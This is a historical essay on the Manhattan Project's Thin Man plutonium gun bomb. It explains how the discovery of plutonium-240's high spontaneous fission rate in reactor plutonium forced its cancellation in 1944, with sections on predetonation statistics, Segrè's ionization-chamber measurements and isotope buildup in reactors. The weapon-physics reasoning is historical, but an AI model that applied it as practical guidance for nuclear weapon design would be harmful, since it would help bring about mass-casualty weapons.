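# Plutonium-240 and the cancellation of the Thin Man bomb, 1943–1944

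## What was Thin Man, and why did stray neutrons threaten it?

Thin Man was the code name of a plutonium bomb that the Los Alamos Laboratory in New Mexico worked on in 1943 and 1944 as part of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build atomic bombs during the Second World War. It was to work like a gun. An explosive charge would fire one piece of plutonium down a barrel into another, and the two together would explode. Its designers had only microgram samples of plutonium, all from a particle accelerator. In April 1944 the first plutonium from a nuclear reactor reached Los Alamos, where physicists found that it also contained plutonium-240, a variety whose atoms split by themselves and release neutrons. In the plutonium that the full-scale reactors were going to make, these neutrons would very probably have set the bomb off before its two pieces had come together. The project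 gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944. That left implosion, which drives the material inward with explosives. According to the US Department of Energy's web history of the project, an implosion weapon at that point "looked like a long shot".

### The physics in brief

An atom's nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines which element the atom is and how it behaves chemically. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Every uranium nucleus has 92 protons, but uranium-238, which makes up more than 99 per cent of natural uranium, has 146 neutrons, and the rare uranium-235 has 143 (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010). Every plutonium nucleus has 94 protons. Plutonium-239 (Pu-239), the isotope that Los Alamos wanted, has 145 neutrons and plutonium-240 (Pu-240) has 146, but the two behave the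 same way chemically.

Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two lighter ones, which releases a large amount of energy. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in 1938 while bombarding uranium with neutrons. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can enter a nucleus without being repelled. Each fission also releases neutrons, on average between two and three. If at least one of these splits another nucleus, and the process keeps repeating, it is called a chain reaction.

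Whether the chain continues depends on how many neutrons escape through the surface of the material before they hit anything. In a small, or subcritical, piece, too many escape and every chain dies out. In a larger, critical mass, fission produces neutrons as fast as they are lost. In a still larger, supercritical mass, the number of neutrons multiplies with each generation. A gun bomb joins two subcritical pieces to form a supercritical mass.

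Some heavy nuclei also split without any particle striking them. This process, called spontaneous fission, releases neutrons too. It is rare in Pu-239 and far more common in Pu-240.

Plutonium could be made in two ways. The cyclotron, a particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence developed at Berkeley, bombarded uranium with fast charged particles and turned a minute part of it into plutonium. According to Morgan (2021), in *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels*, Emilio Segrè and Glenn Seaborg got 28 micrograms from the Berkeley machine, and the method could not have produced enough for a bomb. A nuclear reactor, then called a pile, runs a controlled chain reaction in a large stack of uranium and graphite. The uranium-238 in the stack absorbs spare neutrons and becomes uranium-239, which gives off two electrons, one after the other, and becomes Pu-239. The longer the uranium stays in the pile,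 the more neutrons pass through it, and the more of the new Pu-239 absorbs a neutron and becomes Pu-240.

### The plan of 1943

General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran the Manhattan Project. Under him, J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, which got all its plutonium and uranium-235 from other sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, under Arthur Compton, designed the reactors and worked out the first chemistry of plutonium. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on the site known as Clinton, large plants separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. The chemical company DuPont built a pilot reactor and a small plutonium extraction plant there, and the full-scale production reactors at Hanford in Washington State.

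Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, about two years before anyone expected to have enough uranium-235 or plutonium for a bomb. The laboratory had to have a working design ready by then. According to *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official history, written in 1946 and 1947, every month of delay once the material existed would count as a loss to the war, so the physicists had to get many numbers early, with great difficulty, that would have been easy to get later. For this reason, chemists in Chicago measured the density of plutonium on a sample of a few micrograms. The laboratory also could not develop the design by testing complete bombs, because each test would use up material needed for weapons. It had to measure the parts separately and use theory to predict how they would work together.

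This way of working had an early success. In April 1943 nobody had shown by experiment that plutonium releases neutrons when it splits, although the government had already committed itself to Hanford. In July a Los Alamos group showed that it does, using a barely visible speck of plutonium, which was all there was. *Technical Review to August 1944*, a later part of the same official history, reports that plutonium gave somewhat more neutrons per fission than uranium-235, and that later measurements did not materially improve on the ratio obtained from the speck.

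Such a small sample could be trusted for this measurement because the number of neutrons per fission is a property of a single Pu-239 nucleus, and even a speck holds an enormous number of nuclei like those in a bomb. The rate at which stray neutrons appear in a lump of plutonium, however, also depends on everything else in the lump.

The laboratory chose the gun to join the pieces. Artillery engineers had long experience of firing heavy objects at high speed. Stopping a projectile inside a target and starting a chain reaction there was clearly hard, but it looked soluble. Engineers had no comparable experience with implosion, which required an explosion to begin simultaneously over the whole surface of a sphere and solid metal to then behave in ways that no laboratory had observed. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer argued for implosion almost alone in April 1943. His colleagues let him look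 into it, as Hawkins and colleagues put it, as "something to fall back on" if the gun should "contrary to expectation, fail".

The original plan was for two gun bombs, one using uranium-235 and the other plutonium, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023) also recounts. The plutonium gun got most of the attention because it had to fire at a much higher speed and was further from ordinary gun practice. Working on it first made sense if both guns were possible, since engineers who had mastered it could expect to build the slower uranium gun without meeting anything new in principle.

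William Parsons, a US Navy captain, took over the ordnance division in June 1943, and the physicist Edwin McMillan later ran the gun programme under him. Naval gun designers began work on the plutonium gun in July. The Naval Gun Factory delivered the first two tubes in March 1944, and that month the air force was dropping dummy bombs of the Thin Man shape from B-29s. The casing was 17 feet long because a projectile needs a long barrel to gather speed. The bomb's long shape probably explains its name. Gosling says the name referred to President Roosevelt, but the physicist Robert Serber, who chose it, took it from Dashiell Hammett's detective novel *The Thin Man* to suit the shape. The association with Roosevelt came from a cover story that the air force was altering an aircraft to carry him.

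According to *Technical Review to August 1944*, engineers had "thoroughly proved" the high-velocity gun itself by the time the laboratory abandoned it.

### Going off too soon

Unlike a conventional explosive, a supercritical mass of plutonium needs no detonator, because one free neutron in the right place is enough to start the chain reaction and free neutrons are always present. The popular history *Los Alamos* describes a critical mass as able to sustain a chain reaction and "incapable of not doing so". Cosmic rays are the weakest source of these neutrons, but they alone would set off any supercritical mass within a fraction of a second. The only way to keep such a bomb from exploding is to keep the plutonium in separate pieces until the moment of use.

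The pieces then take time to come together. At first they are far enough apart that every chain reaction dies out. As the projectile nears the target, they barely pass the critical point, so neutrons still multiply slowly and an explosion would be weak. The projectile must travel farther before the material reaches the position that would release the most energy. Throughout this last stretch, a stray neutron can start a chain reaction that does not die out.

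A stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the two pieces are fully assembled. The reaction runs its course in a fraction of a microsecond, while a projectile moving at 3,000 feet per second, the speed planned for Thin Man, takes about a microsecond to travel a millimetre. The pieces therefore barely move before the material heats up and expands, more neutrons escape through its surface, and the reaction stops. This is called predetonation. Its efficiency depends on when the neutron arrives, and Hawkins and colleagues describe it as varying widely between the position where the pieces first become critical and their final position. Gosling describes the low end of that range, in which the bullet and target melt before they meet, a result weapon designers call a fizzle.

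The designers feared a neutron arriving between the critical point and full assembly. Once the bomb was fully assembled, they wanted a neutron, and they planned a special source to supply it on time because a bomb with very few stray neutrons might otherwise fail to go off.

How likely is that? Two quantities matter: the neutron background, meaning the rate at which stray neutrons appear in the material, and the length of the interval. Multiply them, leaving out neutrons that would escape without starting a lasting chain, and the result is the number of dangerous neutrons to expect, x. The chance that at least one turns up is

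P = 1 − exp(−x)

This is the ordinary formula for events that happen at random and independently of each other. To see where it comes from, cut the interval into a large number n of equal slices. The chance of a dangerous neutron in any one slice is about x/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − x/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices become thinner this product approaches exp(−x), which is the chance of a clean assembly, and predetonation takes up the rest. (Spontaneous fission releases its neutrons in small bursts, so a strict calculation would count bursts. The shape of the curve stays the same.)

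If x is 0.1, meaning one dangerous neutron in every ten attempts on average, P is 9.5 per cent. About one bomb in ten goes off early, which a commander might accept. If the neutron background rises tenfold and the gun stays the same, x becomes 1 and P is 63 per cent. With a hundredfold rise, x is 10 and P is 99.995 per cent, so only about one bomb in 22,000 would assemble without going off early.

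These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real weapon. While x is small, the risk grows in proportion to the background, so a designer who underestimates the background by a fifth underestimates the risk by about a fifth, and the gun is somewhat less reliable than expected. If the background is a hundred times higher than estimated, the gun is not reliable at all, and better workmanship could not fix it.

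### Speed against background

Since x is the product of the neutron background and the length of the dangerous interval, a designer can keep it low by reducing either. If the background doubles, halving the interval keeps the risk the same, which requires twice the speed over the same distance. *Technical Review to August 1944* describes assembly time and background as complementary in this sense.

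A faster projectile, however, requires a heavier gun. The projectile's energy rises with the square of its velocity, and according to the same account the gun's weight must too. Twice the neutron background therefore requires a gun four times as heavy, and ten times the background requires one a hundred times as heavy. This weight mattered because Thin Man had to be carried inside an aircraft.

The designers also had very little room to increase the projectile's speed. Ordnance engineers had chosen 3,000 feet per second because it was the practical upper limit for a gun, not because they had calculated that plutonium needed that speed, and they knew that a much higher speed would have been better. Even 3,000 feet per second was an unusual requirement. The existing gun that came closest to meeting it had been unreliable, and the new one had to be far lighter than an ordinary gun of the same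 power. The design was conceivable only because the gun would fire just once. E. L. Rose, an expert on gun design, had pointed out to the laboratory in the spring of 1943 that such a gun did not need to be durable, which meant it could be much lighter. The designers had already used that weight saving to reach 3,000 feet per second and could not use it again.

Guns limited the speed, so the laboratory relied on its chemists to reduce the neutron background by purifying the plutonium. The official historians thought that speed and purity had hardly received equal weight at the beginning. Purer plutonium was a hard thing to ask for, but "the chemists were able to accomplish difficult things", and gains in purity required no extra work from the engineers. Hawkins and colleagues write that for plutonium both the speed and the purity lay somewhat outside the established range, and that "rather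 heroic means" seemed likely to achieve them. I think this is a fair summary of the mood in 1943. People knew that the plan went beyond established practice in both respects, but each was an extension of something familiar.

### Where the stray neutrons come from

Apart from cosmic rays, plutonium has two sources of stray neutrons, and they call for quite different remedies.

One source of stray neutrons is an indirect effect of plutonium's radioactivity. Each gram of plutonium emits about two billion alpha particles, which are helium nuclei, per second. Most of them stop without effect, but one that hits the nucleus of a light element can knock out a neutron, and any piece of metal contains traces of light elements left over from its preparation. Uranium-235 is much less radioactive, so it could contain far more of these impurities. In plutonium, most light elements had to stay below a few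 parts per million, and three of them below one part per million.

Chemists can remove light impurities because these are different elements from plutonium and react differently, but the work was difficult. In late 1942, a scare about purity had already led the project's leaders to ask whether plutonium could be used in a bomb at all. The Los Alamos chemists received their first plutonium only in October 1943 and practised on substitutes until then. They had to invent ways of detecting impurities of a few parts per million in tiny samples, and they needed an air-conditioned building because ordinary dust could contaminate purified plutonium. By August 1944 they were confident that they could meet the purity specification on a production scale. Gosling writes at one point that the bomb designers turned to implosion because they were "unable to solve the purification problem", which is misleading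 unless purification includes the separation of isotopes.

The other source of neutrons is spontaneous fission, which purification cannot reduce because the neutrons come from the plutonium nuclei themselves. Even if one isotope of plutonium is responsible, chemical processing does not separate it from the others. Spontaneous fission therefore sets a minimum for the neutron background. *Technical Review to August 1944* gives this as the practical reason for measuring it, since there was no point in removing more impurities once the background had reached that minimum.

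Purification can remove the neutron background caused by impurities but not the background from spontaneous fission, so its benefit depends on how large the second is. Suppose impurities contribute 9 units and spontaneous fission contributes 1. Perfect purification cuts the total from 10 to 1, a tenfold improvement that justifies the chemists' building. If spontaneous fission instead contributes 100 units, perfect purification cuts the total only from 109 to 100. If 1 unit corresponds to the tolerable x of 0.1 in the earlier example, 100 units correspond to an x of 10, and the bomb fizzles almost every time, however pure the metal is.

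Segrè's group began measuring spontaneous fission at Berkeley and continued at Los Alamos. In 1943, its increasingly reliable results, all from cyclotron-produced samples, indicated that plutonium fissioned spontaneously too rarely to matter much for the gun.

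## How did physicists count fissions in micrograms of plutonium?

Spontaneous fission was a recent discovery when it raised concerns about the gun-type bomb. Willard Libby, a Berkeley chemist, looked for it in uranium in 1939 and found nothing, because it is so rare there. The Soviet physicists Konstantin Petrzhak and Georgy Flerov detected it the following year. The Italian physicist Emilio Segrè began looking for it in plutonium at Berkeley in 1941, the year chemists there discovered the element.

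At first, physicists had too little plutonium to set a limit on its fission rate that would be useful to a gun designer. *Spontaneous Fission* (Segrè, 1950), a summary of the wartime work, reports that the earliest observations totaled about 0.0005 gram-hours and showed no fissions. (A gram-hour is one gram watched for one hour, or a microgram watched for a million hours.) At a rate of 2,000 fissions per gram per hour, they would have detected one fission on average, so seeing none meant only that the rate was probably not much above 2,000.

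### From Berkeley to the cabin

Graduate students Owen Chamberlain, George Farwell, Gustave Linenberger and Clyde Wiegand joined the work. In his autobiography, *A Mind Always in Motion*, Segrè (1993) recalls that Chamberlain first caught his attention by politely finding flaws in his optics lectures. He also recalls that Wiegand saw him struggling to build a power supply, offered to help with a half-disgusted expression, and made a much better one in half an hour. The group set up in a semi-abandoned university shack and later in a building on a small alley in Berkeley.

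The physicists needed quiet because fissions might be weeks apart, and almost any disturbance could cause a false count. The Los Alamos anniversary article *Emilio Segre' Leads the Research on Spontaneous Fission* reports that the detectors registered more counts by day than by night. The physicists suspected cellos playing in the next room, but the cause was the lights, which knocked electrons loose inside the apparatus. Leaving a flashlight on overnight raised the night count to the daytime level.

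In June 1943 the group moved to Los Alamos. Linenberger rode in the moving van with the instruments, while Segrè and Farwell flew. The main technical area was a poor place to measure spontaneous fission. The laboratory was installing a cyclotron and several other accelerators there, and stray neutrons from such machines can split plutonium nuclei, producing the same pulse as a spontaneous fission. Surges in the electrical mains could also be mistaken for fissions. Oppenheimer and the laboratory's governing board were uneasy about a French report of spontaneous fission in polonium, so they gave Segrè the facilities he asked for, and he took a log cabin in Pajarito Canyon, 14 miles away.

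The cabin was left over from a failed commercial ranch, and the group reached it by jeep along a trail where they once met a large rattlesnake. Segrè, quoted in the National Park Service's *Pond Cabin*, described it as a laboratory "the like of which I have never seen before or since". Accounts differ on when work there began. Segrè's autobiography gives June 1943, while the Park Service gives that autumn. According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Hoddeson and Westfall's (2010) history of the Los Alamos laboratory, three of the students drove out daily for eight months before the spring of 1944, which suggests that work began in late summer.

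### Telling a fission from an alpha particle

The physicists counted fissions with an ionization chamber, a gas-filled box with two parallel metal plates and a voltage between them. They deposited plutonium as a thin film on a platinum disc and mounted the disc on one plate. When a nucleus in the film splits, its two fragments fly apart, and one enters the gas and knocks electrons from the atoms along its path. The voltage pulls these electrons toward the opposite plate, which produces a small electrical pulse. An amplifier enlarges the pulse and a mechanical counter records it.

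Plutonium constantly emits alpha particles, which also ionize the gas. According to the laboratory report *Further Investigation of Spontaneous Fission in Plutonium*, the pulse from a fission is ten to twenty times as large as that from a single alpha particle. A circuit called a discriminator could therefore send the counter only the pulses above a chosen height, known as the bias.

This works as long as the alpha particles arrive one at a time. A 20-microgram film, the size the group could safely use in its early chambers at Los Alamos, emits about 45,000 alpha particles a second. Every chamber and amplifier has a resolving time, the interval within which it cannot separate one pulse from the next. If enough alpha particles arrive within that interval, their pulses pile up into one as tall as a fission pulse.

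As a simplification, suppose that all alpha pulses have the same height and that ten together look like a fission. A false count then requires nine other alpha particles to arrive within one resolving time of a given one. If such crowding is rare, the rate of false counts rises with the ninth power of the resolving time and the tenth power of the amount of plutonium. Halving the resolving time cuts false counts by a factor of about 500. Doubling the amount of plutonium doubles the real fissions but multiplies the false counts by about a thousand. The physicists therefore couldn't speed up the experiment just by putting more plutonium on the disc, even when they had more.

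Physicists shortened the resolving time of their detectors. When an alpha particle or a fission fragment ionizes the gas in a chamber, it leaves light electrons and heavy positive ions, which drift slowly. The Berkeley group learned to collect only the electrons, which cross the chamber in about a microsecond, and to use an amplifier that recovered too quickly to respond to the ions. The amplifiers for the early Los Alamos chambers, which held nitrogen, took about a microsecond to respond. Wiegand later designed one for use with argon that responded in a fifth of that time.

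The thinness of the film also mattered, because a fission fragment loses energy quickly in solid matter. One that starts deep inside a thick layer may never get out, or may emerge with too little energy to produce a pulse above the bias. In a thin film, nearly every fragment heading toward the gas reaches it with most of its energy. The narrow gap between the chamber's plates, less than a centimetre in the argon version, helped too. A fragment ionizes the gas most heavily in its first few millimetres, so it lost most of its energy in the gap, while an alpha particle usually hit the far plate with much of its energy left.

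Some alpha particles, however, leave the film at a shallow angle and travel a long way through the gas, close to the plate they came from. They produce larger pulses because they release more electrons and those electrons have farther to travel to the collecting plate. Otto Frisch, a physicist with the British mission at Los Alamos, suggested covering the film with a metal sheet full of closely spaced holes. The sheet stopped particles at shallow angles and let through those that flew more or less straight up. It also stopped many fission fragments, so the physicists needed more plutonium to see the same number of fissions, but it was still worth using because it greatly reduced false counts. With a sheet that let through 13 per cent of the fragments, the equivalent of 600 micrograms of bare film would produce about one false count in a hundred years. Without a sheet, 20 micrograms would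 produce about one a year.

Checking the rate of false counts directly could have taken a hundred years. The group tried to work out a full theory of how overlapping alpha pulses produced them, but gave up because real pulses vary in height and overlap only in part. Instead, they measured the rate at low bias settings, where false counts were frequent. As they raised the bias, the rate fell along a straight line on logarithmic paper through four or five powers of ten. They extended this line to the bias they meant to use, which for one sample gave a predicted rate of one false count in a million minutes, or about two years. They then tested the extrapolation by replacing the plutonium with polonium samples that emitted alpha particles just as rapidly. At settings where they expected one false count every few weeks or less, the polonium samples ran for many weeks without any.

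The group ran the equipment on batteries to avoid interference from the mains. Car batteries heated the amplifier valves, with one bank charging while another ran, and dry batteries supplied the rest of the circuit for four to six weeks at a time. Each unit sat inside a closed metal box. The group also checked the timing of the counts, because electrical interference tends to come in bursts, whereas fissions should occur independently. Segrè reports that 141 fissions recorded from uranium followed the random pattern expected of independent events.

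These precautions guarded against counting too many fissions, but the chamber could also miss some, and a blank record was evidence of no fissions only if the chamber would have registered one had it occurred. To check this, the physicists put a neutron source in a block of paraffin at a fixed distance from the film. The neutrons made the plutonium fission many times a minute, and the physicists compared the count with that from a standard disc of known weight. If the sample gave four-fifths as many counts as the standard, they took it to contain four-fifths as much plutonium. This comparison measured the amount of plutonium whose fissions the chamber could detect, so it accounted for any loss in the film, the screen or the amplifier.

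They also checked the amplifiers regularly with artificial pulses because the equipment drifted. When they changed to argon, the pulses shrank over a few hours, and real fissions would have fallen below the bias unnoticed. The cause was the gas, though they had suspected the rubber gaskets, adhesive tape and stopcock grease. Argon from one company spoiled the pulses, while argon of the same stated purity from another did not, perhaps because packing in the first company's tank valves gave off organic vapour.

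### At most eighteen per gram per hour

By 24 June 1943, measurements at Berkeley had shown that plutonium from the university's 60-inch cyclotron fissioned spontaneously at most five times per kilogram per second, or 18 times per gram per hour. The laboratory considered this rate acceptable for the gun.

The figure is a limit because of the size of the samples. Take a film of 20 micrograms and suppose that its plutonium fissions at exactly the limiting rate:

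0.00002 grams × 18 fissions per gram per hour = 0.00036 fissions per hour

That is one fission in about 2,800 hours, or 116 days. In that time the film emits some 450 billion alpha particles, and the instrument must not register any group of them as a fission. Running several chambers side by side shortens the wait, but four chambers would still need a month on average to record one fission. A physicist who has seen one fission or none cannot determine the rate, and can conclude only that a much higher rate would probably have produced more.

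For substances that gave no fissions, Segrè's summary gives as the limit the rate that the group would have calculated from a single fission. The formula from the predetonation example applies here. If a substance should produce x fissions on average during the observation, the chance of seeing none is exp(−x). At the limiting rate x is 1 and the chance is 37 per cent, so a blank record does not exclude even the limit itself with much confidence. At five times the limit the chance is only 0.7 per cent, so a blank record firmly excludes rates several times the limit.

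Later counts show how uncertain the June 1943 limit was. After about 10,000 hours of observation, cyclotron plutonium had produced 12 fissions, which Segrè converts to 0.010 per gram per second. That is 36 per gram per hour, twice the limit. If that limit was based on observing no fissions, the two results do not really conflict, because a true rate of 36 would have produced an average of two fissions in the earlier exposure, and none about one time in seven. Counting statistics alone made the later figure uncertain by nearly 30 per cent, and Segrè warned that the risk of a spurious count grows with the hours of observation. By comparison, his group recorded 310 fissions in 381 hours from 38.6 milligrams of ordinary uranium, enough to determine the rate to within about 6 per cent.

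An error of a factor of two in the measured fission rate mattered fairly little for the gun. The designers needed to rule out a rate a hundred times higher, and the measurements did that well for the material in the chamber.

### Neutrons from the sky

In 1943, the group was surprised to find that uranium-235 seemed to fission spontaneously more often at Los Alamos than at Berkeley. If spontaneous fission depended only on the nucleus, the rate should have been the same in both places. The difference was due to altitude. Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce neutrons, and more of these reach a mountain laboratory than one at sea level. The slow ones split uranium-235 easily, so many of the fissions that seemed spontaneous were actually caused by neutrons.

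Segrè gives the rates per second. Converted to fissions per gram of uranium-235 per hour, they are:

| Conditions | Apparent rate |
|---|---|
| Berkeley, wooden building, no shield | about 37 ± 13 |
| Near Los Alamos, light wooden building, no shield | 56 ± 8 |
| Near Los Alamos, with a cadmium shield | 4 ± 1.4 |
| Best value by 1945, with boron shielding and a final correction | 1.1 ± 0.6 |

The difference between the Berkeley and Los Alamos measurements is not much larger than their combined uncertainty, and alone it would have been weak evidence. The cadmium test was far more convincing. Cadmium absorbs slow neutrons but does not affect spontaneous fission, and a thin layer of it removed more than nine-tenths of the counts. For the long runs, the group surrounded the chambers with boron oxide, because a thick layer of boron stops nearly all neutrons below 200 electron volts. The final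 figure is about a fiftieth of the unshielded one.

Gosling dates the discovery to December 1943 and describes how it helped the uranium gun. Because the uranium itself emitted fewer neutrons, the pieces could come together more slowly, so the gun could be shorter and lighter. The uranium could also be less pure, since the design could tolerate more neutrons from impurities.

Later accounts have confused this episode with the plutonium problem. An obituary of Chamberlain combined the two, saying that cosmic rays explained most of the fissions and that the remainder still forced a redesign of the bomb. Bernstein (2007), in *A bet, Little Boy, and spontaneous fission*, corrected the obituary, explaining that plutonium-240's high spontaneous fission rate has nothing to do with cosmic rays and that the uranium bomb kept its gun design. Segrè himself mixed the two subjects in a 1983 interview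 with the writer Richard Rhodes, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Emilio Segrè's Interview*. Rhodes asked about cosmic rays and uranium-235, and Segrè answered with the story of plutonium from the reactor.

The cosmic-ray correction, too, could only help the case for plutonium. Neutrons from outside add fissions to the count and never remove any, so an upper limit set with an unshielded chamber would remain valid, and shielding could only lower it.

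### One kind of plutonium

An ionization chamber detects a fission but doesn't show which isotope produced it. For uranium, the group could work out each isotope's fission rate because it had samples with different mixtures of isotopes. The ratio of uranium-238 to uranium-235 is about 141 to 1 in ordinary uranium, and was about 1 to 3 in the enriched material used in one set of measurements. Each sample's total rate is the sum of the two isotopes' contributions, so two mixtures give two equations, which are enough to find the two unknown rates.

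All the plutonium available in 1943 came from cyclotrons, so the figure of 18 fissions per gram per hour described only the mixture of isotopes that the Berkeley cyclotron had made. At that rate, a bomb's worth of this material would release few enough neutrons of its own for a gun to work. To apply the figure to the plutonium that Hanford was going to make, the laboratory had to assume that a reactor would produce nearly the same mixture. More hours in the cabin with the same samples would have turned the limit into an accurate rate for cyclotron plutonium, but would not have tested that assumption. Several researchers had already suggested that the two kinds of plutonium might differ, but the group had no reactor plutonium to measure until April 1944.

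## Why did cyclotron plutonium contain so little Pu-240?

Cyclotron plutonium contained little Pu-240 because a uranium-238 nucleus must absorb two neutrons, one after the other, to become Pu-240, and in a cyclotron hardly any nucleus absorbed the second. Los Alamos had therefore been wrong to assume that a reactor would make nearly the same mixture of isotopes.

### Two ways of making plutonium

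The cyclotron's charged particles made Pu-239 indirectly. According to *239Pu*, an entry in a database of isotope discoveries, Joseph Kennedy and his colleagues at Berkeley fired deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, at beryllium. This knocked out neutrons, which then struck a uranium compound. Some of the uranium-238 absorbed a neutron and became uranium-239, which soon decayed into neptunium-239. The chemists extracted the neptunium and waited for it to decay into plutonium, which yielded half a microgram of Pu-239. The plutonium that formed after the extraction could not absorb a second neutron because it was no longer in the beam.

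*Emilio Segre' Leads the Research on Spontaneous Fission* gives a different account, in which the deuterons struck the uranium itself. The group probably did not make its fission samples that way. Segrè lists direct deuteron bombardment as the way to make another isotope, Pu-238, which fissions spontaneously even faster than Pu-240. Five parts per million of Pu-238 would have produced more fissions than the group ever counted in cyclotron plutonium.

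In a reactor, new plutonium stays inside the uranium, where it remains exposed to neutrons. A slow neutron that enters a Pu-239 nucleus usually splits it, but about one time in three the nucleus captures the neutron and becomes Pu-240. Figures in *Further Investigation of Spontaneous Fission in Plutonium* imply that in a reactor, a Pu-239 nucleus is more than a hundred times as likely as a uranium-238 nucleus to capture a neutron without splitting. Pu-240 therefore starts to build up while the uranium still contains only a trace of plutonium.

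### How the share of Pu-240 grows

Call the neutron exposure E and the number of uranium-238 nuclei U. For each unit of exposure, let a be the chance that a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron, and b the chance that a Pu-239 nucleus captures one and survives. While the exposure is light, the uranium is hardly depleted, so Pu-239 builds up steadily:

Pu-239 = a × U × E

To find the amount of Pu-240, multiply this by b and by the exposure that the Pu-239 nuclei have received since they formed. The first nuclei to form receive nearly all of E and the last receive almost none. Because they form at a steady rate, the average is E/2:

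Pu-240 = (a × U × E) × b × (E/2) = ½ × a × b × U × E²

Dividing the second result by the first gives the ratio of the two isotopes:

Pu-240 / Pu-239 = b × E / 2

Pu-239 grows in proportion to the exposure and Pu-240 in proportion to its square, so the ratio between them grows in proportion to the exposure. With every quantity set to 1 at the lowest exposure, the amounts are:

| Neutron exposure | Pu-239 | Pu-240 | Pu-240 as a share of the plutonium |
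|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

The quantity of uranium, U, cancels out of the ratio, so a gram of plutonium and a microgram contain the same share of Pu-240 if they have had the same exposure.

The formula is an approximation for light exposure. Under heavy exposure, neutrons destroy a noticeable part of the Pu-239, and the Pu-240 captures neutrons too. In its report, the laboratory calculated the correction for this and found it too small to matter for its own samples. The group later confirmed the predicted growth of Pu-240 in those samples. Uneven exposure matters more, because the amount of Pu-240 depends on the square of the exposure. If half of a uranium rod receives an exposure of 1 and the other half 3, the rod contains as much Pu-239 as one that receives 2 throughout, but 25 per cent more Pu-240 (1² + 3² = 10, against 2² +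 2² = 8). For the fuel rods at Hanford, the laboratory estimated this effect at about 14 per cent.

Since Pu-239 also grows in proportion to exposure, the share of Pu-240 rises in proportion to the concentration of plutonium in the uranium. That concentration therefore gives a rough indication of the Pu-240 share in the cyclotron material without a neutron count. In 1942 the project bombarded hundreds of pounds of uranium with neutrons from a cyclotron at Washington University in St Louis to make barely visible amounts of plutonium for its chemists. The concentration of plutonium was so low that the uranium must have had an extremely light exposure.

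### Why Pu-239 rarely splits by itself

A small share of Pu-240 matters because it fissions spontaneously far more often than Pu-239. Seaborg (1951), in *Some Comments on the Mechanism of Fission*, listed 36 spontaneous fissions per gram per hour for Pu-239 and 1.66 million for Pu-240, about 46,000 times as many.

Bohr and Wheeler (1939), in *The Mechanism of Nuclear Fission*, treated the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Stretching the drop takes energy because it enlarges the surface. But the protons in the two ends repel each other electrically, and once the drop has stretched far enough, this repulsion drives the ends apart. The energy needed to stretch it that far forms a barrier to fission. A neutron from outside can bring in enough energy to carry the nucleus over the barrier. A nucleus left alone lacks that energy and can split only by tunnelling, a quantum effect that gives it a minute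 chance of passing through the barrier.

In the version of the theory that Segrè summarized, a nucleus takes the right shape for fission about 10²¹ times a second, and its fission rate is that number multiplied by its chance of getting through the barrier each time. By Seaborg's figure, Pu-240 would have a half-life of 120 billion years if it decayed only by spontaneous fission, so its chance of getting through is about 2 in 10⁴⁰ per attempt. For Pu-239, the chance is about 4 in 10⁴⁵.

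These chances depend exponentially on the barrier. They are roughly exp(−91.5) for Pu-240 and exp(−102) for Pu-239, so a 12 per cent larger exponent makes fission 46,000 times rarer. Seaborg's *Activation Energy for Fission* (1952) used a formula in which each extra million electron volts (MeV) of barrier lengthens the half-life about 70 million times. By that formula, an extra 0.6 MeV, on a barrier Seaborg put at a little under 6 MeV, would account for the whole difference between the two isotopes. The 0.6 MeV figure is rough because the formula came from calculations for uranium-238.

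Why should Pu-239 have the more effective barrier? Protons pair off with protons inside a nucleus, and neutrons with neutrons. In Pu-240 every particle can have a partner, while in Pu-239 one neutron is left over. In the early 1950s the Berkeley chemists compared enough isotopes to show what the odd particle does. Ghiorso, Higgins and colleagues (1952), in *Spontaneous Fission of U234, Pu236, Cm240, and Cm244*, added a rate for Pu-236, which makes it possible to set four isotopes of plutonium side by side:

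| Isotope | Neutrons | Spontaneous fissions per gram per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pu-236 | 142 | 58 million |
| Pu-238 | 144 | 7.7 million |
| Pu-239 | 145 | 36 |
| Pu-240 | 146 | 1.66 million |

Among the three even isotopes, each added pair of neutrons makes the nucleus larger without adding to the electrical repulsion, and fission becomes several times rarer. If Pu-239 followed this pattern, it would fission about 3.5 million times per gram per hour, but its real rate is about a hundred thousand times lower. Pu-239, the isotope the laboratory wanted and the only one it had been able to measure, is therefore the exception. Pu-240 fissions about as often as the pattern predicts.

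Odd nuclei also fission more slowly in other elements. Seaborg's table gives 24.8 fissions per gram per hour for uranium-238 and only 1.2 for uranium-235, although uranium-235 has fewer neutrons to dilute the repulsion between its protons and should fission faster. Experiments that split nuclei with gamma rays also pointed to a slowing effect, because odd nuclei such as uranium-235 and Pu-239 needed energies 0.4 to 0.5 MeV nearer the top of the barrier than uranium-238 did. When Seaborg plotted the logarithm of the half-lives of even nuclei against the square of the number of protons divided by the total number of protons and neutrons, most lay near a straight line. Ghiorso and colleagues found that their new isotopes fitted the line fairly well, except that uranium-234 and possibly two others were clearly slower, and they concluded that the line marked a limiting rate.

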